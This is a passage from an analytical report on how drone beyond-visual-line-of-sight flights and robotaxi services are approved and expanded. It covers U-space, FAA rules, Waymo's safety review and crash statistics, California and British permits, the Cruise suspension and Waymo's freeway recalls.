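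SORA's categories are broad. A suburb with 600 people per square kilometre falls into the same population band as one with 4,900, although a crash in the second is about eight times as likely to hit somebody. Still, an operator who wants to move to a busier area has to repeat the assessment and cannot rely only on a clean record over fields.

### U-space and Britain's temporary areas

SORA covers one operator at a time. Since January 2023, EU countries have been able to manage several operators in the same place by designating *U-space* airspace, where drone operators must use traffic-management services. Certified providers authorise each flight, identify drones, warn operators about restricted zones and tell them about nearby traffic. A country can also require conformance monitoring.

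The EU has adopted a different rule from the American proposal for crewed aircraft that don't transmit their position. In uncontrolled airspace, a crewed aircraft may enter a U-space block only if it transmits its position. In controlled airspace, air traffic controllers can change the boundaries of the block to keep drones and crewed aircraft apart. Pilots without the equipment lose access to some airspace, but they can see on a chart where the requirement applies. Under the American proposal, the same pilots could fly almost anywhere at low level without knowing whether a drone with right of way was approaching.

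The drawback of the European approach is that shared flight is limited to designated blocks of airspace. A country has to assess each block before opening it, so expansion depends on how quickly officials can complete the assessments and how much airspace other pilots are willing to give up.

Britain has used *temporary danger areas* for many BVLOS trials, which keep other traffic out much like the corridors described above. The Civil Aviation Authority has been moving towards *temporary reserved areas*, which other aircraft can enter on set conditions, such as broadcasting their position and getting permission from a controller. This lets drones start to share airspace with crewed aircraft while the authority still controls which ones. A good record in a reserved area would be evidence of how drones handle cooperative traffic, but not much evidence of how they would handle a glider that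 strayed in without a transponder.

### Crashes and flight totals

Zipline began delivering blood in Rwanda in 2016 and had completed more than a million commercial deliveries on four continents by April 2024, according to AOPA. If a million deliveries caused no deaths on the ground, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound on the risk of about three deaths per million deliveries. But nearly all of those flights used fixed-wing drones that drop parcels by parachute. Zipline's newer system hovers over customers' homes and lowers parcels on a tether, so much of the old record does not apply to it.

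Amazon's drones have crashed several times. In December 2024, two fell within minutes of each other in light rain at a test site in Oregon. Records from the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation showed that bad readings from a laser sensor had caused the software to register the drones as landed and cut their motors in flight. A recent software update had made the sensor more prone to such errors. Amazon suspended deliveries in January 2025 and resumed them that spring after changing the software.

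In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. Amazon paused flights there for a few days while federal investigators began work. A mapped area can change after approval, and checking drones' flight plans against one another does not reveal new obstacles such as a crane.

In 2022 a Wing drone weighing only a few kilograms came down on power lines near Brisbane and cut off electricity to about 2,000 customers. It hit no one, so a measure based on injuries would have missed most of the harm.

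None of these incidents gives a crash rate by itself. To make one possible to calculate, companies would have to publish flight hours for each model and software version, along with every loss of control. The number of deliveries is a poor substitute for flight hours, because a delivery may be anything from a two-minute hop across a car park to a long flight between towns.

Near misses with crewed aircraft are even harder to count. AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans*, on an earlier GAO report, says that small drones often don't appear on radar and that the FAA cannot verify many of the sightings that pilots report. The sightings also include drones whose owners ignore the rules. CSIS notes that the National Football League recorded more than 2,800 drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums in the 2023 season. A rise in reported sightings may therefore have nothing to do with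 delivery companies, and a low number would not prove that their flights are safe.

### What rule-makers took from the trials

The Dallas flights influenced the FAA's proposed rule. In the proposal, the agency said it had learned from the trial that companies could effectively govern many aspects of a shared traffic system themselves, because they had committed to a common technical standard. It then proposed to certify private traffic services nationwide. The staged trial clearly supplied evidence for the next stage, although companies that know regulators are watching may cooperate better than they would as ordinary competitors.

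The waivers were less useful for deciding whether drones or crewed aircraft should yield, the question that has caused the most trouble. Most waivers relied on ADS-B to detect crewed aircraft, so even a perfect record would reveal little about encounters with aircraft that don't broadcast. Operators also chose where to apply, and had good reason to choose places with little other traffic. Even a large number of waivers could therefore show only that BVLOS flight works in those places, which doesn't settle who should yield over a farm.

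Some operators complain that the FAA did not use even the experience it had. Zoldi's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that operators told an industry meeting in 2025 that a substantial gap remained between the flights they already had permission to make and those the FAA's proposed rule would allow. Manufacturers and public safety agencies also warned that the rule's limits on foreign-made aircraft would exclude most drones now in use. An operator with years of safe flights might then have to switch to a different drone, to which little of the operator's record would carry over.

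Daleo reports that the FAA's BEYOND programme, which finished in 2025, identified further challenges, and that the agency has started a second phase to study them. DroneXL pointed out that the FAA also named new test sites in January 2026, too late for their data to inform a rule due the next month. The agency's long-term plans depend on two-way communication between drones and crewed aircraft, but GAO found that it still had no clear milestones or division of roles for developing this.

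Part 108 could at least improve future evidence. According to the FAA's fact sheet, operators would report each drone's flight hours, along with losses of control, unplanned landings and malfunctions that lead to flights into unauthorised areas. The agency could then calculate failure rates by model, much as it does for airliner engines. The fact sheet does not list close encounters with crewed aircraft among the reportable events, though data on them would help most in deciding which aircraft should give way.

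## Robotaxis: how service areas are drawn and enlarged

Robotaxis share the streets with other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, because a city can't clear them the way an aviation authority can close a block of airspace to everyone except drones. Companies therefore build the limits of the car's restricted domain into its software and the booking system.

### Maps and geofences

A robotaxi's service area depends first on the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to drive. A detailed map shows which streets fall within the ODD. If the ODD excludes freeways, for example, the map marks every freeway and ramp as closed to the car. The company then draws a geofence around the streets it wants to serve. This area is often smaller than the ODD would allow because the company also needs depots, chargers and staff nearby.

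The route planner searches only the permitted streets, so a car in normal service rarely has to react to the geofence. If a customer asks to go somewhere else, the app can refuse the trip or suggest a drop-off point inside the boundary. This design also makes some withdrawals quick. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports a ban on Waymo's freeway driving. After a ban like this, a company can close one type of road on the map and keep serving the rest.

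Maps go out of date, however, sometimes within hours, as when a road crew moves its cones. The California DMV's deployment rules require manufacturers to certify that they continually update their maps as streets change. Between updates, the car's sensors have to detect any differences between the map and the street.

### When the weather changes mid-journey

A car can plan its route around a closed road, but fog can set in halfway through a trip. California asks manufacturers to list such conditions in their applications and describe what the car will do when it meets one. A driver in the car or at a remote station may take over, or the car may pull over by itself or continue until it reaches a safe place to stop.

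If nobody takes over the driving, the car should reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that makes a crash less likely when the trip should not continue. The California DMV distinguishes a *remote driver*, who can steer and brake in real time, from a *remote assistant*, who can give the car advice or a new goal, or tell it to stop, but does not drive it.

Stopping is not always safe. A car that stops in a traffic lane in fog may be hard for the next driver to see, and California requires a failing car to move out of active lanes only "to the extent practicable". Weather also affects many cars at once. If fog covers a district where 200 robotaxis are working, all of them may need somewhere to stop within a few minutes. A company can reduce the problem by watching the forecast and refusing new trips before the fog arrives.

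### From safety drivers to paying passengers

Companies usually start with a safety driver behind the wheel, then send the car out empty. Next they carry employees, invited riders and finally the paying public. They tend to add faster roads, worse weather, airports and new cities later.

Each step adds new risks. Removing the safety driver puts no passenger at risk if the car is empty, but people outside lose the protection of a human ready to brake. Carrying employees adds pick-ups and drop-offs, when the car has to stop at a busy kerb and a passenger may open a door in front of a cyclist. Paying customers choose their own destinations and hours, so a fleet that used to test on quiet weekday afternoons may have to pick up passengers outside bars at closing time.

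The stages can overlap. Nuro, which is developing a robotaxi service with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, began road tests with safety drivers in December 2025, according to Future Transport-News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*. Selected Uber employees began trying the service in April 2026. Nuro then held one permit to test cars without a driver and another to carry passengers with a driver present. It could therefore test driverless operation and passenger service separately before combining them.

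### Waymo's twelve criteria

A company has to judge its own car ready before it asks a regulator for permission. Waymo's paper *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company makes that judgement. Waymo's summary of the paper, *Safe to Deploy*, says that the same analysis applies to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles.

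The review uses twelve criteria, which fall roughly into three groups.

| Group | Criteria | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Possible faults and attacks, and whether the system meets its written requirements |
| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance; collision risk; impeded progress; traffic rules; vulnerable road users; high-severity situations | How the car is likely to perform, judged from tests, simulations and earlier driving |
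| Known problems and monitoring | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety | Whether staff have dealt with known bugs and risks, and can catch new ones in service |

Waymo tests collision avoidance in conflicts that another road user starts, such as a van pulling out, and compares the car's performance with that of a reference driver. One reference is a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road, a higher standard than an average human driver. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score, so good results with vans should not hide poor ones with cyclists.

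The collision-risk criterion covers ordinary driving. Analysts predict the number of collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compare it with the rate for human drivers. They count real collisions and also simulate how recorded incidents, including near misses, could have turned out, so the accuracy of the prediction depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

"Impeded progress" covers cars that stop improperly, drive too slowly or get stranded. Waymo sets target rates for such events and considers whether they happen near high-speed roads, how long they delay other vehicles and how much they raise the risk of a collision. The acceptable rates depend on the planned size of the fleet, which makes sense because a city can cope with one stranded car more easily than with fifty.

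The high-severity criterion comes closest to addressing Koopman and Wagner's worry that dangerous situations may be missing from a developer's data. Waymo lists the foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, tests the car in them, and tracks how often its staff discover new ones. If the list keeps growing quickly, it is clearly incomplete. A statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate can show roughly how much is missing. If testers have recorded 1,000 dangerous events, and 40 of them are the only examples of their kind, then about 4% of future events will be of kinds nobody has seen. Favarò and colleagues do not say whether Waymo uses this method.

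The last group deals with known problems. Staff rate each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, even if it has caused none so far. Any risk that remains above "very low" after repairs becomes an escalated issue with a deadline. Once the cars are in service, the field safety team watches for new dangers, and Waymo can suspend part or all of the service.

The evidence for a new Waymo release comes partly from tests of that release and partly from the records of earlier releases that Favarò and colleagues call "behaviorally relevant". Waymo's staff must decide which miles driven by earlier releases still count, and their paper gives no formula for doing so.

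### Three tiers of approval

Each method in the review has an expert owner who recommends performance targets and writes a report on how the new release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision and is accountable for it.

Targets pass through the same three tiers before each evaluation begins, so the board cannot look at the results first and then choose targets that the car has met. Certified safety experts who did not develop or run the methods write the safety case, and another reviewer checks it for bias. These steps help guard against wishful thinking, but everyone involved works for the company that wants to expand.

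### How approval limits a release

The Safety Board also decides how the company will deploy a release. It can leave a difficult condition, such as denser fog, out of the approved ODD. It can release the software to a few cars first, with extra monitoring to see whether they perform as predicted. It can cap the fleet's total mileage and choose how to divide the miles between cities.

A mileage cap limits expected harm because that harm depends on both the crash rate and the distance driven. Suppose Waymo's analysts think a release will cause at most 0.1 serious crashes per million miles in a city they know well, and at most 0.5 in a new city where they are less certain. If the fleet drives a million miles divided equally between the two cities, the upper estimate is 0.3 serious crashes. If only a tenth of the miles are in the new city, the estimate falls to 0.14. The company still gets 100,000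 miles of experience there, and can raise the share later if the cars do well.

The split matters even when the cars have the same ODD everywhere. In an example from Favarò and colleagues, the ODD may allow the same intensity of rainfall in two cities, but one city may get more rain or have less predictable weather. Waymo has many such differences to weigh. When Britain launched its permit scheme in 2026, the company was serving eleven American metropolitan areas and giving more than 500,000 rides a week, according to the British government's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles*.

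These controls resemble the exposure caps in confidence bootstrapping, but rely on judgement instead of an equation. The board can therefore respond to a problem that no formula anticipated, but the controls are also easier to loosen when the company is in a hurry.

### What outsiders cannot check

The paper publishes no target values. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first discuss which measures to use and then agree on minimum benchmarks. They also say that no criterion dominates the others and that Waymo does not formally rank them by priority. The final risk assessment is qualitative. A single event can still block a release or restrict cars already in service, and both have happened at Waymo.

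It makes sense to consider the criteria together, because a car could meet a pass mark for crashes and still cause other problems. For example, it could have an excellent predicted crash rate because it stops whenever it is unsure, but then get stuck in front of ambulances.

But without the targets, an outsider cannot tell whether a release met them, or whether Waymo lowered one after a disappointing result. If a release avoids collisions better than the last one but leaves cars stranded more often, the board could reasonably approve it, restrict it or send it back, and nobody outside could check which decision the evidence supported. The paper also does not give the mileage caps or the split between cities, so the public cannot know how cautious an expansion was.

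Airlines faced a stricter test in this respect, because the FAA published the engine shutdown rates that aircraft had to meet. Waymo could publish its targets and results for each release while still weighing them as a whole. Until it does, outsiders can judge a release mainly by the crashes that occur once it is on the road.

### California's required test miles

A regulator can ask for more than the company publishes. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires each application to describe the safety case, and can demand further information and consult outside experts. The DMV issues permits in three steps: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment outside a test programme (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

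The rules adopted in April 2026 set a minimum test mileage for each move to the next stage. The table combines the deployment rules with the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, which covers testing.

| Permission sought | Ordinary vehicles | Low-speed vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Driverless deployment | Another 50,000 without one | 10,000 | 500,000 |
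| Later expansion of deployment | 25,000 | 10,000 | 250,000 |

Truck companies may do up to four fifths of each total in other states if they give California the same reports.

Fifty thousand miles is very little driving for a fleet, since 100 cars each covering 100 miles a day would finish in five days. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one per 17,000 miles. Given the human crash rate that Kalra and Paddock used, a car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would still have a nearly 40% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash.

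The limit is weaker still for rare conditions. The DMV wants miles from throughout the intended ODD but sets no minimum for each part of it. A car that drove 1% of its 50,000 test miles in fog would have only 500 foggy miles. Even if it had no failures in them, that would rule out only failure rates above about one per 170 miles.

The test miles are more useful for measuring frequent problems. A company applying for driverless deployment must report its collisions, hard braking and immobilised vehicles from the previous 12 months. If its cars get stuck once every 1,000 miles, 50,000 miles will produce about 50 cases, enough to estimate the rate reasonably well and look for common causes. The mileage rule is therefore better suited to collecting this data than to testing crash safety.

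Companies can complete the 25,000 miles required for a later expansion with or without a safety driver. The driver protects the public on unfamiliar roads, but may also prevent the failures that the testing is meant to reveal. The DMV would learn more if it also asked for a simulation of what the car would have done each time the driver took over.

### The second California permit

A company that wants to carry the public also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new DMV rules left the commission's requirements unchanged.

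The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) began in 2018 with two pilot programmes, one for cars with a driver and one for cars without. It then added two deployment programmes, which let companies charge fares and offer shared rides (CPUC, 2020). Waymo received its driverless pilot permit in November 2022, and the commission approved fares in San Francisco for Waymo and Cruise in August 2023, according to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

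Waymo's 2026 expansion shows how the DMV and the CPUC divide the work. The DMV approved a larger area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. CPUC staff then reviewed Waymo's updated passenger safety plan and approved it on August 14, six and a half months after the company submitted it. The decision allowed Waymo to expand in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

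The commission can also restrict who may ride. A CPUC proposed decision from September 2026 on its programme rules deferred the question of children travelling alone. An unaccompanied child is harder to serve than an adult because the child may not know what to do if the car stops in an unsafe place.

CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* provides copies of the permits and the ODD of each company with a driverless deployment permit. The public can therefore check where a company may operate, but not how well its cars scored before it applied.

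### States without a mileage requirement

According to Sidley, California is the only American state that requires a set number of test miles for a permit, so elsewhere more depends on the company's own review. A mileage rule matters less than requiring an official to read the safety case, with the power to refuse approval, because 50,000 miles prove little about serious crashes.

The SELF-DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, could also weaken California's control. Sidley wrote in May 2026 that the bill would bar states from restricting the introduction of automated driving systems if the manufacturer has developed a safety case. Much would then depend on whether anyone outside the company had to find that case convincing.

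### Britain's temporary permits

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but does not expect it to be fully in force before late 2027. To allow pilots sooner, the government brought forward the part that covers passenger services (Jones Day, *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads*, 2026). Companies have been able to apply for permits since mid-May 2026 (Bambridge, *UK opens door to robotaxis becoming commercial passenger services*, 2026).

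A British permit can last up to five years, but the first pilot permits will run for about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*. Operators must apply for renewal between six and two months before the permit expires. An operator with a 12-month permit would therefore apply six to ten months into it, with at most ten months of service to show. British operators must reapply even if nothing has gone wrong, whereas a California deployment permit stays valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up.

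British local authorities also have more power. According to the government's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), every licensing authority in the area must consent to a service that resembles a taxi or private hire car. San Diego's transit agency wanted Californian cities to have a similar say. The requirement gives local people influence, but a company that wants to serve several neighbouring districts may have to persuade each one.

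Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service on September 3, 2026, with cars licensed as private hire vehicles, which must have a human driver. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported the next day that the new driverless permit route was still unused.

Transport for London approved up to 15 cars for a one-year supervised trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). The cars have a driver at the wheel and can travel within London except to its airports, which are difficult to serve. A customer matched with one can switch to an ordinary car before it arrives.

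If each of the 15 cars drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 550,000 miles in a year, eleven times California's minimum for driverless testing. But even a year without a crash would reflect both the software and the people supervising it. To support a driverless application, Wayve would have to show what its cars would have done each time a driver stepped in if the driver had not.

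## Robotaxis: what happened as they expanded

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo reports on its safety data page that they had 82% fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Both percentages depend on an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on those streets.

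### Building a human benchmark

Waymo calculates a human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, because its own freeway mileage is still too small for a comparison. It then adjusts the human rate to match where its cars drive, since each mile is more dangerous in a crowded district than in a quiet suburb.

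Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two to the human total, while a collision between a robotaxi and a human driver adds one to Waymo's. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting each crash once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Police also never hear about many crashes. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and raises the human injury rate by nearly half to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rate for serious injuries, so that comparison, if anything, favours the human drivers.

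The table gives the number of vehicles in crashes with any injury, per million miles.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
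| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less from city to city than the human benchmark does. The size of the reduction in each city therefore depends mostly on the company's estimate of how often human drivers crash there.

Serious crashes are rare even over this distance. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had three, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the cars' long-run average over the same distance is 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of about 85% to 99%. The range for injury crashes is narrower, at roughly 79% to 85%, because there were more of them (about 182). These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark.

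Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and excludes crashes whose reports it has not obtained. The count could therefore miss a few serious crashes, but even six more would leave the reduction at 84%.

Results for a single city can be much weaker than they look. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two there over the same distance. Cars no safer than the average driver would have had a 15% chance of avoiding any.

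The company doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its total is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that distance is enough only for a fleet with no deaths.

### What outside researchers accept and dispute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Companies must report robotaxi crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, and until 2025 they had to include even light scrapes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read these reports and assessed whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police.

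That test left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. The rate was 68% lower than human drivers' rate in the same areas, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Earlier studies had found reductions of 55% and 64%, which suggests Waymo kept its crash rate down as it expanded to more streets.

The weakness of this method is that companies write the reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar test and found that the written accounts often leave out facts recorded elsewhere on the form. When the form named a police agency but the written account never mentioned the police, the model classified 46% of the crashes as too minor to report.

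Teoh and colleagues found that 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor had some police involvement. If that share also holds for Waymo's driverless cars, a deliberately harsh count that treats all of those crashes as reportable would still leave a reduction of about 44%, down from 68%.

The results differ most in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. The different crash types explain some of the gap, since Teoh and colleagues' figures show a 76% reduction for injury crashes alone. They also compared Waymo's cars, which then drove mostly within the city, with human drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland. Human drivers tend to crash less per mile outside dense districts, so this comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage. Waymo's adjustment corrects for this difference, and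 Waymo publishes the data others need to check it.

Another dispute concerns empty cars. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside who could be hurt. A smaller share of crashes injure someone when the car is driverless than when a human is driving, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of that difference. This estimate concerns how harmful crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%, so empty cars cannot explain most of the result.

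Rear-end collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Its injury crashes were 96% below the benchmark at intersections but only 48% below it for rear-end collisions. In the two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS sample, other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo car 13 times, and a Waymo car ran into another vehicle twice.

Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a service safe, because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Their result applies only to Waymo, because no other company in their data had published enough mileage for outsiders to calculate its crash rate. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

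### What a pooled total can hide

Even an accurate total is a poor guide to the safety of a small new part of the service. Suppose 5 million of Waymo's 271 million miles had been on a new type of road, where its cars were in injury crashes as often as human drivers. The overall reduction in injury crashes would have been 81% instead of 82%, a difference too small for anyone to notice.

Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles supplied 89% of the miles, so the total mainly reflects Waymo's oldest markets. The company had 13 operating areas by November 2026 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), and eight of them are missing from the published comparison. Waymo also combines miles across software versions, because each version alone has too few for firm conclusions. The combined figure is a reasonable measure of the service's record so far,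 but it does little to help a regulator decide on a new road or software release.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, expanded on much less evidence. On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

The CPUC approved Cruise mainly on the basis of a passenger safety plan and the deployment permit Cruise already held from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The city's fire department had complained that driverless cars had obstructed its crews dozens of times, but the CPUC's programme set no limit on such incidents. John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted in favour, acknowledged that the data needed to compare the cars with human drivers did not yet exist.

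The driving record was too short to fill that gap. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) analysed about 750,000 driverless miles that Cruise had reported to the CPUC and found a higher crash rate for Cruise's cars than for Waymo's driverless cars. Later in 2023, Koopman put each company's total at about 5 million miles. Even 5 million miles without a serious injury would have ruled out only serious-injury rates above 0.6 per million miles, about one and a half times the human rate in Waymo's San Francisco benchmark.

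The next day, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district and blocked traffic. A week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

On October 2, a human driver hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. The car's software misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A car should normally move out of traffic after a crash, but here doing so probably made her injuries worse.

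Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it that part of the video at their first meeting, but Cruise disputed this. On October 24, less than eleven weeks after the CPUC's approval, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it had concluded that the company misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise then stopped driverless operation nationwide. It later signed a consent order with NHTSA over the incomplete reports, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

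Teoh and colleagues name two crashes that were each enough to shut down a driverless programme, the dragging and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Under American aviation rules, by contrast, an airline cannot lose its approval solely because of a high rate of engine shutdowns. That leniency depends on honest reports, because a regulator that learns about failures mostly from the company cannot manage a staged expansion if the company leaves some out.

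The overall safety of Cruise's cars is hard to judge. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that someone might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023, but had no matching mileage to calculate a rate. They thought the Cruise car was, or might have been, the main cause in 22% of its crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. With so few crashes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

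### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo took far longer to prepare for freeways. Employees and their guests rode on them for more than a year before the company offered freeway rides to some of the public in November 2025.

The first known setback came six months later. On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo paused freeway driving in several cities that month, including San Francisco and Los Angeles, to improve how its cars handled roadworks. In June it recalled more than 3,800 cars because their software could take them into closed freeway construction zones at speed, according to Dent's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that some had driven past signs saying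 the ramp was closed.

By October the cars were back on the freeways and entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Those three probably involved the cars that KQED reported entering a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

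At about the same time, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 came upon a *traffic break*, in which police vehicles hold back the traffic behind them. The car tried to overtake and moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

On November 11, the DMV judged Waymo's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" and restricted both the company's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department noted that the Burlingame incident happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

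Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars continued to operate on ordinary streets, so this withdrawal was much narrower than Cruise's.

### Why a year of testing was not enough

Employee testing can miss this kind of fault because closures are uncommon. Suppose a fault causes cars to enter one closure in fifty. If they encounter only 30 closures during testing, there is a better than even chance that the fault never appears. In a public fleet that encounters 500 closures a month, it will appear about ten times a month. The number of closures encountered in testing therefore matters more than the length of the test programme.

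Waymo's return to the freeways after the first failure is harder to defend. By June, the company knew which situation its cars had mishandled, and it could have staged hundreds of closures with cones, signs and trucks. If it did, the tests were not realistic enough to reveal the remaining faults.

Waymo told ABC News that the incidents the DMV had flagged caused no injuries or collisions (*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). According to the recall documents, none of the eleven closed-lane incidents caused injuries or collisions either. This is weak evidence of safety, because eleven entries into closed lanes without a collision are statistically compatible with a collision risk of almost one in four per entry.

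### Conditions for a return to the freeway

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo announced two recalls on November 20. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and the second concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. According to Rivers, each recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet.

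Waymo had corrected the hand-signal fault with new software before it filed the notice. It had no final fix for the problem with closed lanes as of November 30, and its remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Earlier in the year, it had similarly responded to a problem with flooded roads by first imposing a restriction.

Before the DMV lifts its order, Waymo must provide enough evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The department has not announced a number of closures that the cars must pass.

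The incidents were frequent enough to suggest how long a fix should be tested. There were eleven in the 40 days to November 9, slightly more than one every four days. At the same volume of freeway driving, about 11 days without an incident would show, with 95% confidence, that a fix had lowered the rate, and about 110 days would show that it had cut the rate to a tenth. Both periods should be somewhat longer, because three of the incidents were probably at a single closure and so are not independent.

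Waymo's test cars, which still have trained staff behind the wheel, presumably cover far fewer freeway miles than the public service did. Waymo could make up for this by deliberately sending them to closures. The DMV would then need to know how many closures the cars had passed and how often the staff had intervened, since a month with few closures would prove very little.

### Whether the school-bus fix worked

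When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, other drivers generally have to stop because children may be about to cross. Waymo issued a software recall in 2025 after its cars had driven past stopped school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA was investigating whether the cars were still doing so, according to *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026).

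Robotaxi software is easier to test on school buses than on freeway closures, because the buses' lights and stop signs are fairly standard and a company can hire a bus and put it on a closed track. If the old software illegally passed one bus in a hundred, 300 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the new software did better. The encounters should include harder cases, such as a bus on the far side of a wide road or one half hidden behind a truck.

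Driving past a bus usually hurts nobody, so it doesn't affect the injury rate. Even a crash that injures a child barely changes the rate for a fleet this large. The National Transportation Safety Board has opened an investigation into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Removing one such crash from Waymo's published comparison would change the reduction in pedestrian injury crashes only from 93% to about 94%.

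### Low crash rates and temporary rules

Waymo's crash rate was low while its cars repeatedly failed in a few uncommon situations. The published rates end in June 2026, before the autumn incidents, but the eleven entries into closed lanes would not have changed the rates anyway, because they injured nobody and did not happen on surface streets.

In most of these failures, somebody had changed the rules of the road for a few minutes or hours, and the car had to recognise both the change and that person's authority to make it. For example, a road crew closes a lane that the map shows as open, an officer stops cars that would otherwise have the right to go, or a bus driver puts out a sign that halts the whole street. Even millions of miles of ordinary driving give a car little practice at this. Cruise's dragging incident and the flooded roads do not fit this pattern, but they were also rare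 events for which routine driving was poor preparation.

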